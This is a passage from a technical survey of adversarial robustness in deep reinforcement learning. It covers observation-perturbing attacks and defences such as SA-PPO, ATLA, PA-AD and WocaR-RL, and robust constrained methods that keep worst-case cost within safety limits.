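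The Hopper result probably makes the idea look worse than it is. The algorithm used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the value of states but not of actions, so the training attack looked for the false state with the lowest value. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this doesn't measure how bad the resulting action is in the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which shares several authors with their paper, reports that a defence of the same kind scored 2,755 on Hopper without an attack but only 291 under the most harmful attack, lower than the 636 of a policy with no defence.

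### A decision process with false readings

Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process the set $B(s)$ of false readings allowed in state $s$. At each step, the adversary picks a reading $\nu(s)$ from this set, the policy chooses an action for that reading, and the environment moves on from the true state. If the policy and the adversary are both fixed, the value of a state satisfies

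$$V^{\pi,\nu}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V^{\pi,\nu}(s')\big].$$

The action probabilities depend on the false state $\nu(s)$, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$. If the lane-keeping car is 10 centimetres right of centre and its sensor reads 20 centimetres too far left, the false state puts the car 10 centimetres left of centre. The policy then steers right, which would be correct from that position, and the car moves further from the centre.

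For the most harmful adversary against a fixed policy, a minimum goes in front:

$$\underline V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma \underline V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any starting guess converges to the policy's worst-case value. This works because the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own. The policy never changes, so it counts as part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the false reading $\tilde s$, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the next state has probability

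$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\tilde s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

A large penalty rules out readings outside $B(s)$. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary.

The agent's side of the problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among policies that look only at the current reading, there may be no best one, even if policies can randomise. A simpler example than theirs shows why. A car is at the left or right edge of its lane and has one step, in which it earns a reward of 1 if it steers towards the middle. The adversary can make either edge look like the other. A policy that always steers right earns 1 from the left edge and 0 from the right, and one that always steers left does the reverse. A policy that follows its sensor earns 0 from both, because the adversary swaps the readings. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average from each edge, which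 no deterministic policy can match at both. No policy is best from both edges, because that would require earning 1 from each. A best policy does exist in this example if the objective is a fixed weighted average of the rewards from the two edges.

### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to limit the damage. Their bound uses the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the largest difference in probability that two policies can give to any set of actions:

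$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\underline V^\pi(s)\big]\le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big),$$

where $\alpha=2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]$ times the largest possible reward at one step. A policy that acts almost the same on every allowed reading loses little. But the bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas two discounted totals can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is informative only if no allowed reading shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1%. It motivates a training penalty but says little about how a trained network will perform.

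For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\tilde s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\tilde s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big).$$

The sum runs over the states the agent visited. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss. As with images, training minimises a loss that an adversary tries to maximise, but here the adversary maximises the change in the action and needs no correct label. A plain gradient search can't start at $s$, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on the penalty over all of $B(s)$. Training then lowers that bound. For Q-networks, a similar penalty discourages the network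 from scoring a different action highest under any allowed reading.

SA-PPO applies the method to PPO. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 376 numbers in its state, the version with the noisy search scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks. Ordinary training scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest. The gain on Hopper was smaller, from 734 to 1,403 under the strongest attack.

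*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) introduced a variant called RADIAL, which builds an adversarial loss from verified bounds on the network's output. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes two forms of this loss. The first is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under any allowed perturbation. The second, which worked better for Q-networks, computes a range of possible values for each action and penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and those of the other actions.

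### Alternating training with a learned adversary

A smooth policy can still choose a dangerous route. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* gives an example on a small grid with traps. The agent uses a table instead of a neural network, so it makes no approximation errors. Even so, an adversary that reports a neighbouring cell as the agent's position can repeatedly lead it into a trap. A policy with a memory of eight internal states almost removes the effect.

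The method proposed there, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains both players in turn:

1. With the adversary frozen, the agent plays a batch of episodes in which it sees only perturbed readings, and PPO updates its policy.
2. With the agent frozen, the adversary's network takes the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$. The algorithm moves $s+\Delta$ to the nearest point in $B(s)$ and shows the result to the agent.
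3. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward, PPO updates the adversary, and the cycle repeats.

Pinto and colleagues also alternated between two players, but their agent saw the true state, so it faced an ordinary Markov decision process whenever the adversary was frozen. An agent that sees false readings faces a partially observable process, where earlier readings help it work out the true state, so ATLA can also use an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM weakens one guarantee, because the proof that an adversary can find the worst attack by solving an ordinary Markov decision process assumes a policy without memory. An LSTM policy may respond differently to the same reading at different times, so an adversary that sees only the current state may miss the worst attack.

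The learned adversary was much stronger than earlier attacks. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 numbers in its state, an ordinary PPO policy scored 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. It scored −872 under the learned adversary because the robot moved in the wrong direction.

ATLA's value as a defence depended on the task, as did the benefit of adding the smoothness penalty. On Ant, ATLA's worst score across all the attacks was 33 with a plain network and 716 with an LSTM, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO. Adding the smoothness penalty to the LSTM version raised its score to 3,765. On Walker2d, the LSTM version scored 3,219 without the penalty and 3,239 with it.

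### A director and an actor

When the observation is an image, an adversary like ATLA's has to choose thousands of pixel changes at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made this problem smaller in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* A false observation does harm only by changing what the policy does, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. In their attack, PA-AD, a learned "director" therefore decides how the action probabilities should change, and an "actor" searches for an observation that changes them that way.

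The director outputs a direction $d$ with one number per action. These numbers sum to zero, since the probabilities must still sum to 1. The actor isn't a learned policy. It uses the gradients of the agent's network to solve

$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\big\|\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big\|\quad\text{with}\quad \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\ \text{pointing along } d .$$

Suppose a policy in Pong assigns probabilities of 0.7 to moving up, 0.2 to staying still and 0.1 to moving down. The director might output $(-1,0,1)$, and the actor would then search for pixel changes that shift as much probability as possible from up to down. The director's reward is the negative of the agent's, so over many episodes it can learn to give up a little reward now to steer the agent into a state where it will do badly later. If the agent's policy is deterministic, the director outputs a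 target action instead of a direction. For robots with continuous actions, the actor searches for the sensor reading that brings the agent's action closest to that target.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, paired with an exact actor, produces the most harmful adversary within the budget. The proof relies on the fact that at least one such adversary pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to search over directions. In practice, both the director and the actor are approximate. PA-AD reduced a Pong agent's score from 21 to −21 with pixel changes of 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an adversary that learned to output images directly left the score at 20. But on HalfCheetah, the older learned adversary cut an ordinary policy's score to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. PA-AD also needs access to the agent's network,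 whereas the older method only needs to run it.

Sun and colleagues then used PA-AD as the opponent in ATLA's training loop and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared four training methods on Walker2d, limiting the perturbation at each step to 0.05 on the normalised state. PA-AD was the strongest of the five attacks they tried against all four methods.

| Training method | Clean reward | Reward under PA-AD |
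|---|---|---|
| PPO without a defence | 4,472 ± 635 | 804 ± 130 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 4,487 ± 61 | 1,042 ± 153 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,842 ± 475 | 1,224 ± 770 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,178 ± 529 | 2,248 ± 131 |

These results are from 2021 and are averaged over 50 episodes, with standard deviations after the ± sign. They show how much a robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it. The ATLA policy had kept a reward of 3,239 under every attack in the paper that introduced it, but PA-AD reduced this to 1,224. On Hopper, PA-ATLA scored 2,521 under PA-AD, against 1,232 for ATLA, but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. Under the worst attack on each policy, PA-ATLA therefore led by about 300 points, roughly the size of the variation between episodes.

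### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

ATLA and PA-ATLA both use extra episodes to train an attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues removed the need for these episodes in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), a year before Liang and Sun's paper criticising uncoupled perturbations. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), estimates a policy's worst-case value from episodes the agent has already collected.

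They start from the set of actions that an adversary could cause the policy to take:

$$\mathcal A_{adv}(s,\pi)=\{a:\ \pi(\tilde s)=a \text{ for some } \tilde s\in B(s)\}.$$

The worst-attack Bellman operator then assumes that the worst action in this set will follow at the next step:

$$(\underline{\mathcal T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{adv}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

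Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward after action $a$ in state $s$. This equation uses the worst action in the reachable set, whereas an ordinary Bellman equation uses the action the policy chooses in $s'$. If two estimates of $Q$ differ by at most $D$, their minima over the same set also differ by at most $D$, and discounting reduces that bound to $\gamma D$. Applying the equation repeatedly therefore converges to a single answer, which Liang and colleagues prove is the policy's worst-case value under this budget.

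The set of reachable actions is hard to compute exactly, because the budget allows infinitely many readings. Bounds on the network's output provide a substitute. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. For example, take a network with one input $y$, two hidden units and a steering angle as output:

$$h_1=\max(0,y),\qquad h_2=\max(0,1-y),\qquad a=0.1h_1+0.1h_2 .$$

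If the true reading is 0.5 and the budget is 0.2, then $y$ and both hidden units lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Combining the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a steering angle between 0.06 and 0.14. The angle is actually always 0.1, because $h_2$ falls by exactly as much as $h_1$ rises. The interval is wider because it is calculated as if both units could be at their lowest together. It always contains every reachable action, but it also includes actions that no reading can produce.

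For robots, Liang and colleagues use a tighter version that also works backwards through the network. For games with a fixed list of actions, they count an action as reachable if its highest possible score exceeds the lowest possible score of every other action. A set that is too large can only lower the minimum, so an exact calculation would give a pessimistic estimate of the worst case. But WocaR-RL estimates $Q$ with a neural network, the worst-attack critic, and on the robot tasks it searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps. Errors in the critic or the search can make the estimate too optimistic.

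Liang and colleagues compared the estimates with actual rewards under the PA-AD attack on Walker2d and Ant. The two followed similar trends during training, but their scales differed because the algorithm normalises rewards. The comparison therefore can't confirm that the estimates stay below the true worst case.

WocaR-RL trains the policy with three losses:

$$L=L_{RL}+\kappa_{wst}L_{wst}+\kappa_{reg}L_{reg}.$$

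The first is the loss of the underlying algorithm, such as PPO. The second favours actions with a high worst-case value. If two routes home earn the same reward without an attack but one passes close to a bomb, the second loss favours the route farther from the bomb. The third is a smoothness penalty weighted by the importance of each state, $w(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)-\min_aQ(s,a)$. In one of the highest-weighted states in Pong, the ball was close to the agent's paddle, where a wrong move loses a point.

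Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA on Walker2d under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps and half the running time. In the Atari game BankHeist, with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, all the defences did well against a gradient attack that treats each frame separately. WocaR-RL scored 1,214, while RADIAL and the smoothness penalty both scored 1,176. The differences were larger under PA-AD, an attack that plans ahead. WocaR-RL scored 754, RADIAL 508, the smoothness penalty 489 and an ordinary Q-network 102. Without an attack, WocaR-RL scored 1,220, slightly below the ordinary network's 1,308.

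The operator also works for perturbed actions. The reachable set is then every action within $\varepsilon$ of the one the policy chose, so no network bounds are needed. The 2025 method of Nie and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses an operator of this kind.

### Changes outside the budget

All of these defences assume that a per-step budget describes the changes that matter. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this assumption with other small changes to Atari images, such as altered brightness and contrast, blur, rotation by a few degrees, shifts of one or two pixels and compression artefacts. These changes require no knowledge of the policy, yet they harmed ordinary policies about as much as a purpose-built attack, and sometimes more.

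Korkmaz then compared ordinary training with RADIAL and with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty for Q-networks on BankHeist and Pong, measuring the share of the achievable score that each policy lost. In nine of the twelve tests, all three policies lost more than 95%. The clearest exception was blur in BankHeist, where the policy trained with the smoothness penalty lost 0.3% and the ordinary policy lost 98%. These results suggest that adversarial training often gives no protection against such changes, but they don't support Korkmaz's broader claim that ordinary policies are more robust.

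That claim rests on a separate experiment in which Korkmaz varied the size of each change. With brightness offsets between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy collapsed while the ordinary one was almost unaffected. If these offsets are on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, they all exceed the change of 1 that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their Atari experiments. In that case the collapse does not violate any guarantee, but it is still a serious practical weakness, because a change in lighting can easily exceed one grey level.

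An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), points to a possible cause. Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbations that fool policies trained with and without adversarial training. Those that fool adversarially trained policies were more concentrated at low spatial frequencies, which correspond to broad changes across the image. Training against fine pixel noise may therefore leave a policy more sensitive to changes such as overall brightness.

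Two works from 2024 repeat the criticism. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* restates the conclusion that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that adversarially trained policies are sensitive in similar directions to ordinary ones. Both cite Korkmaz's experiments for these points, so neither confirms them independently. The direct comparison covers only two defences for Q-networks, both on Atari games. It didn't test ATLA, PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL, or robots whose observations are short lists of numbers. In the WocaR-RL paper, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only perturbations within a norm budget and that real attacks may take other forms, such as a patch in the image.

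### What the methods optimise

These methods all protect reward, and none includes a cost limit. The smoothness penalty comes from a bound on lost reward, the adversaries in ATLA and PA-AD receive the negative of the agent's reward, and WocaR-RL estimates the lowest total reward. In the lane-keeping task, the reward is minus the squared distance from the centre, so a step at 1.6 metres has a reward of −2.56 and a step at 1.4 metres has a reward of −1.96. The training objective does not account for the lane boundary at 1.5 metres. The worst-attack operator can also estimate cost if a maximum replaces the minimum, and later methods use it this way.

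The budget is also the same at every step. ATLA's adversary and PA-AD's director plan over whole episodes, so their successive perturbations may be related, but the allowed set $B(s)$ depends only on the current state. WocaR-RL relies on this when it takes a separate minimum at each next state. If the perturbation at one step restricted the perturbation at the next, the reachable actions would depend on the state and the previous perturbation, so $Q$ would need that perturbation as an additional input.

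## Why robust reward does not secure safety, and worst-case limits on cost

A defence that protects only reward can work as designed and still produce a policy that exceeds its safety limit. Suppose an agent can drive fast or slowly, and an adversary can lower the reward (attack A) or raise the cost (attack B). The cost limit is 1.

| Policy | Under A (reward, cost) | Under B (reward, cost) | Worst reward | Worst cost |
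|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8, 0 | 11, 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Slow | 6, 0 | 7, 0 | 6 | 0 |

Reward-only robust training compares the worst rewards, 8 and 6, and picks the fast policy, whose worst cost is three times the limit. Longer training doesn't help, because the adversary always uses A against the fast policy, and the cost under A is zero. This can happen wherever unsafe behaviour also earns more reward. For example, a tailwind may help a car arrive sooner but also push it over the speed limit.

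The correct problem has two worst cases:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu}V_r^{\pi,\nu}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\nu'}V_c^{\pi,\nu'}\le d .$$

The adversary $\nu$ that lowers the reward most need not be the adversary $\nu'$ that raises the cost most. Either adversary may disturb the dynamics, as in the work described below, or the observations, as in later attacks on safe policies. In the example, only the slow policy meets the cost limit, so it is the solution, with a guaranteed reward of 6.

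### The Lagrangian method

Without an adversary, the Lagrangian method puts a price $\lambda\ge 0$, called the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-d).$$

Training alternates between two updates, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and each $\eta$ is a step size:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\big(V_r^{\pi}-\lambda V_c^{\pi}\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(V_c^\pi-d)\big).$$

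The first update improves the policy with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed. The limit $d$ drops out because a constant has no gradient. The remaining objective, $V_r-\lambda V_c$, is the policy's value when the reward at each step is $r-\lambda c$, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this update. The second update raises $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

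### One adversary or two

An obvious way to add an adversary is to have it minimise the same $L$ that the agent maximises. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) proposed this design because an earlier method prepared the agent for the worst case of either reward or cost, but not of the two combined. Its adversary starts from the ordinary dynamics and gradually makes them harder. Combining the new objective with this gradual training performed best overall in tests on inventory management and safe navigation.

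The example shows how this design can fail. Against the fast policy, A gives a total of $8+\lambda$ and B gives $11-2\lambda$, so the adversary chooses B only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1. At $\lambda=0.5$ the totals are 8.5 and 10, so it chooses A. The measured cost is 0, which is below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls and B's total rises further above A's. Eventually $\lambda$ reaches zero and stays there. Training ends with the fast policy and no recorded violations, because the adversary never tried B, the attack that breaks the limit.

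The starting value of $\lambda$ determines the outcome. At $\lambda=2$, the fast policy's worst total is 7 and the slow policy's is 8, so the agent drives slowly. Then $\lambda$ drifts down to 5/3, where the fast policy becomes the better choice. The adversary then chooses B, the measured cost is 3, and $\lambda$ rises again. It stays near 5/3 unless a large step carries it below 1.

The adversary and the Lagrange multiplier update both act to lower the total. Combining B with a high multiplier could lower the fast policy's total without limit. But the two are updated in turn, and when the multiplier is low, neither can lower the total by changing alone. Switching from A to B would raise it, and so would increasing the multiplier under A.

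A separate cost adversary avoids this problem because it maximises cost and ignores $\lambda$. It always uses B against the fast policy, so the measured cost is 3 for any $\lambda$. The fast policy's total becomes $8-2\lambda$ and the slow policy's becomes $6+\lambda$, so the agent prefers to drive slowly once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. With a step size of 0.1, a single update raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7, which is above this threshold.

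However, the penalty weight doesn't settle. It falls while the agent drives slowly, and training soon repeats a cycle of one fast round and two slow ones. The worst-case cost averaged over the cycle is exactly 1, but a developer who stops training after a fast round keeps the fast policy. Someone therefore has to check the worst-case cost of the deployed policy itself.

### What a fixed penalty can and cannot do

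A simpler alternative is to write the penalty into the reward, as $r-\lambda c$ with a fixed $\lambda$, and use reward-only robust training. Its advantages are that $\lambda$ can't fall to zero, one adversary is enough, and the methods from the previous two sections apply unchanged. In the example, the fast policy's penalised total under B is $11-3\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 5/3 makes training choose the slow policy.

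A penalty even gives a bound on cost. Let $W$ be a policy's worst penalised total and $R_{\max}$ the highest reward it can earn under any attack. Since $V_r-\lambda V_c\ge W$ for every adversary,

$$V_c\le\frac{R_{\max}-W}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=10$, the slow policy has $W=6$. Even if we set $R_{\max}$ generously at 11, its cost can't exceed 0.5, which is within the limit. If some policy avoids all cost under every attack, a large enough penalty will keep cost within the limit, provided training finds the best policy for the penalised reward.

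In the Lagrangian version with two worst cases, the search for the multiplier also has an upper bound. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin $\zeta$ even in the worst case. They prove that the best multiplier is then at most $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, which is 20 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\zeta=10$.

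But using a penalty doesn't guarantee the best policy within the limit. If the example also includes a medium policy, with a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 1 under either attack, that policy should be chosen, because it meets the limit and has a higher reward than the slow policy. No fixed penalty selects it, though. With a penalty below 5/3, the fast policy has a higher worst penalised total than the medium policy, and with a penalty above 5/3, the slow policy does. At exactly 5/3, the fast and slow policies both score 6 and the medium policy scores 5.83.

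When the worst cases for reward and cost are taken separately, the medium policy is best for any cost multiplier between 0.25 and 1.5, and the multiplier stops changing there because the cost equals the limit. A fixed penalty also doesn't specify the limit. If the reward is rescaled or the adversary's budget changes, someone has to find a new penalty and check the resulting cost. The bound on cost holds only if $W$ is the true worst case, which an imperfect adversary may not find.

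### The first robust constrained methods

In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) combined the cost limit with worst-case dynamics in what they called a robust constrained Markov decision process. Their uncertainty set contains every transition rule within a certain distance of the one estimated from data, and this distance shrinks as the number of observed transitions grows. The set is rectangular, so the worst case can differ for each state and action.

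They define separate worst cases for the main objective and the constraint, but their published algorithm computes only the one for the main objective and measures the constraint cost there. They argue that a developer can choose whichever worst case matters more, because both totals arise along the same trajectory. A deployed agent does face only one system, but nobody knows in advance which one, so the limit has to hold in all of them. In the driving example, the algorithm would measure the fast policy's cost under A and detect no violation. Their experiment, on ordering stock to meet random demand, compares only returns, so it doesn't show whether the method keeps to its limit.

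In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) estimate the worst cases for reward and cost separately. They learn one value function for reward, which takes the lowest value over the possible next states, and another for cost, which takes the highest. The policy maximises the first minus $\lambda$ times the second, and the worst-case cost is used to update $\lambda$. They show that both value estimates converge when the policy and $\lambda$ are fixed, but this result does not cover the case where the policy and $\lambda$ change too.

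Mankowitz and colleagues trained agents on six simulated robot tasks with limits on quantities such as joint speed. The agents acted only in the ordinary simulator. At each step, the software also computed the next state in three altered versions of the simulator, for example with a longer pole or a shorter thigh, and the value updates used the worst of these. They then tested the policies on nine or ten alterations that the agents had not trained on. The table gives averages over all tasks for two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit.

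| Which worst case training used | D4PG reward | D4PG overshoot | DMPO reward | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Every version had a cost limit, so the comparison isolates the effect of training for the worst cases. Training for the worst-case reward raised the reward but left the overshoot almost unchanged. Training for the worst-case cost reduced the overshoot by more than a third, but costs still exceeded the limit by an average of 0.10. That is about as large as the limit itself, which was 0.1 or 0.115 in the tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues describe in detail.

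On a walking robot, the two versions without worst-case cost learned to meet the limit in the ordinary simulator, and their multipliers $\lambda$ quickly fell to zero. The same policies then did badly at meeting the limit when the robot's thigh length changed. The versions with worst-case cost kept a positive multiplier, and their costs stayed well below the limit, which suggests that they were more cautious than necessary.

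Wang and colleagues found that the updates in both of these methods treat the worst-case dynamics as fixed, even though they change with the policy. An update may therefore fail to improve the worst case. Their robust primal-dual method uses the true gradient of each worst-case value and adds a small, shrinking penalty on $\lambda$ to stabilize it.

The method provably reaches a stationary point to accuracy $\epsilon$ in on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps. At a stationary point, neither update changes much, but the policy need not be the best one. If $\lambda$ ends below its upper bound, the policy exceeds the cost limit by at most $2\epsilon$ in the worst case. The proof assumes that the gradients are smooth and that some policy keeps the cost below the limit by a margin.

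In one concrete case, Wang and colleagues let the next state be arbitrary with a small probability $\delta$ and smooth the worst-case value to obtain a gradient. On three small problems, the non-robust method violated the worst-case limit, while the robust methods stayed within it and Wang and colleagues' method earned more reward than the earlier approach. The constraint signal was mostly random numbers, so these tests are more a check of the optimisation than of safety.

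### Why strong duality can fail

A constrained problem has strong duality if replacing the constraint with a penalty of the right weight gives the same optimal value. Ordinary constrained decision processes have this property whenever some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit. The proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, some memoryless policy produces any given average of their shares, so the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set, which lets a penalty recover the optimal value.

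With an adversary, a policy's worst reward and worst cost may occur in different systems, where the policy divides its time differently among states. Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which averaging two policies' worst-case shares of time doesn't give the worst-case shares of any policy. The usual proof of strong duality needs such averaging, so it doesn't work here, but strong duality could still hold. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state counterexample to strong duality.

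The agent earns 1 per step in its home state and nothing in the other state. A second signal pays 1 per step in the other state, and its discounted total must reach a required minimum. The agent can stay at home or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the adversary sets. From the other state, the agent always returns home. The worst case for reward is that leaving succeeds too often, and the worst case for the requirement is that it succeeds too seldom. If the agent tries to leave with probability $x$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the two worst-case totals are

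$$V_{\text{reward}}=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875x},\qquad V_{\text{required}}=\frac{0.125x}{0.5+0.0625x}.$$

Suppose the required minimum is 0.1. The agent must then try to leave at least 42% of the time, and its best reward is 1.727. The Lagrangian method can't find this policy because, for any multiplier, the Lagrangian is highest at $x=0$ or $x=1$. Choosing $x=0$ violates the requirement, and $x=1$ gives a reward of only 1.455. The two tie at a multiplier of about 2.45, where the Lagrangian is 1.755, about 0.03 above the best reward that meets the requirement. Without uncertainty about the system, every $x$, including the optimal one, would tie at the critical multiplier.

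The paper's numerical example sets the requirement at 1, but no policy can meet it because the highest worst-case total is 2/9. The reported gap of 21/22 is therefore not valid. The formulas do give a valid gap for a requirement of 0.1.

Memory closes the gap in this example. An agent that tosses a weighted coin before each episode, then tries to leave throughout the episode (45% of the time) or stays throughout, meets the requirement and earns 1.755. A memoryless policy can't do both, because it would have to try to leave at most 37% of the time to earn that much in the worst case for reward, but at least 42% of the time to meet the requirement.

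Whether strong duality holds therefore depends on which policies are allowed. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof, by a different Zhang and co-authors from those cited earlier, that it does hold for another class of policies. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves that, for rectangular uncertainty sets, a randomised policy that uses the current state and an added cost variable does as well as any policy that remembers its whole history.

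### What later methods guarantee

Even with strong duality and the right Lagrange multiplier, gradient steps may not find the right policy. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, constructed an example with only two possible systems. From one policy, a change of action improves the objective in the first system and worsens the constraint in the second. The two effects cancel, so the gradient of the weighted sum of objective and constraint gives no direction for improvement, although a much better policy exists.

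Their remedy was to stop adding the two terms. The epigraph form sets a target $y$ for the worst-case reward and minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

$$\min_\pi\max\Big\{\,y-\min_\nu V_r^{\pi,\nu},\;\;\max_{\nu'}V_c^{\pi,\nu'}-d\,\Big\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, some policy meets both the target and the limit. Suppose only the fast and slow policies are available. With a target of 7, the fast policy has a shortfall of 2 and the slow policy has a shortfall of 1, so neither passes. With a target of 6, the slow policy has a shortfall of 0, so it passes. Repeatedly halving the range of possible targets finds the highest achievable one. Each gradient step uses only the larger shortfall, so the two gradients can't cancel.

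Kitamura and colleagues presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for these problems. An erratum now withdraws the guarantee because the proof assumed that gradient steps on the larger shortfall couldn't get stuck at a bad policy, which is false in general. The erratum also reports a later proof that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, so there is almost certainly no efficient method for every case. The objection to adding the gradients still holds, but the epigraph form is now a heuristic.

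*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) returns to the single adversary on the Lagrangian. Mirror descent moves a policy in the direction that helps most while penalising distance from the old policy. The agent applies it to its action probabilities, and the adversary applies it to the transition probabilities. With exact values and gradients, the error in the robust Lagrangian shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, or exponentially if the objective also rewards randomness in the policy. When the method estimates these values and gradients from $T$ samples, the rate is $1/T^{1/3}$.

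The guarantees assume bounded costs, starting states that cover the whole state space, and a convex, rectangular uncertainty set. They also assume that for every system in the set, some policy keeps the cost below the limit by a margin, though it may be a different policy for each system. A car might have one safe policy for wind from the left and another for wind from the right, but none that is safe in both. Bossens and Nitanda write that this condition implies strong duality, which is true for each fixed system, but the two-state counterexample meets the condition and still has a duality gap. In their experiments, the method scored significantly better than the baselines, both on average and in the worst case, on a measure that subtracts penalties for broken limits from the reward.

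Ma and colleagues avoid prices altogether, so their method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, doesn't depend on strong duality. It keeps a record $d_0$ of the worst-case reward of the best acceptable policy so far and evaluates the current policy at each round:

1. If the policy meets every limit and the record, within a tolerance, the method stores it and sets $d_0$ to its reward.
2. If the policy breaks a limit, the method improves only the worst-case value of that constraint.
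3. If the policy meets the limits but falls short of the record, the method improves only its worst-case reward.

In the driving example, the fast policy exceeds the cost limit, so the method reduces cost until it reaches the slow policy, which it stores. The published pseudocode has no policy update for the case where a policy is stored. Taken literally, it would stop improving at that point, so it presumably omits a further step that improves reward.

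The theorem guarantees that after $T$ rounds, the expected shortfall in reward is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, and that the policy exceeds each limit by at most an amount of the same form. Here $c$ measures how far apart two systems in the uncertainty set can be. The theorem assumes that the worst-case values are estimated accurately and that every policy visits every state often enough, even in the worst case.

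The term in $c$ doesn't shrink with more training, and it is largest when robustness matters most. Ma and colleagues added it after reviewers' comments revealed an error in the first version. They also acknowledge that a non-robust method, trained only on the ordinary system, should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the robust method, and the evidence for preferring it comes from the experiments.

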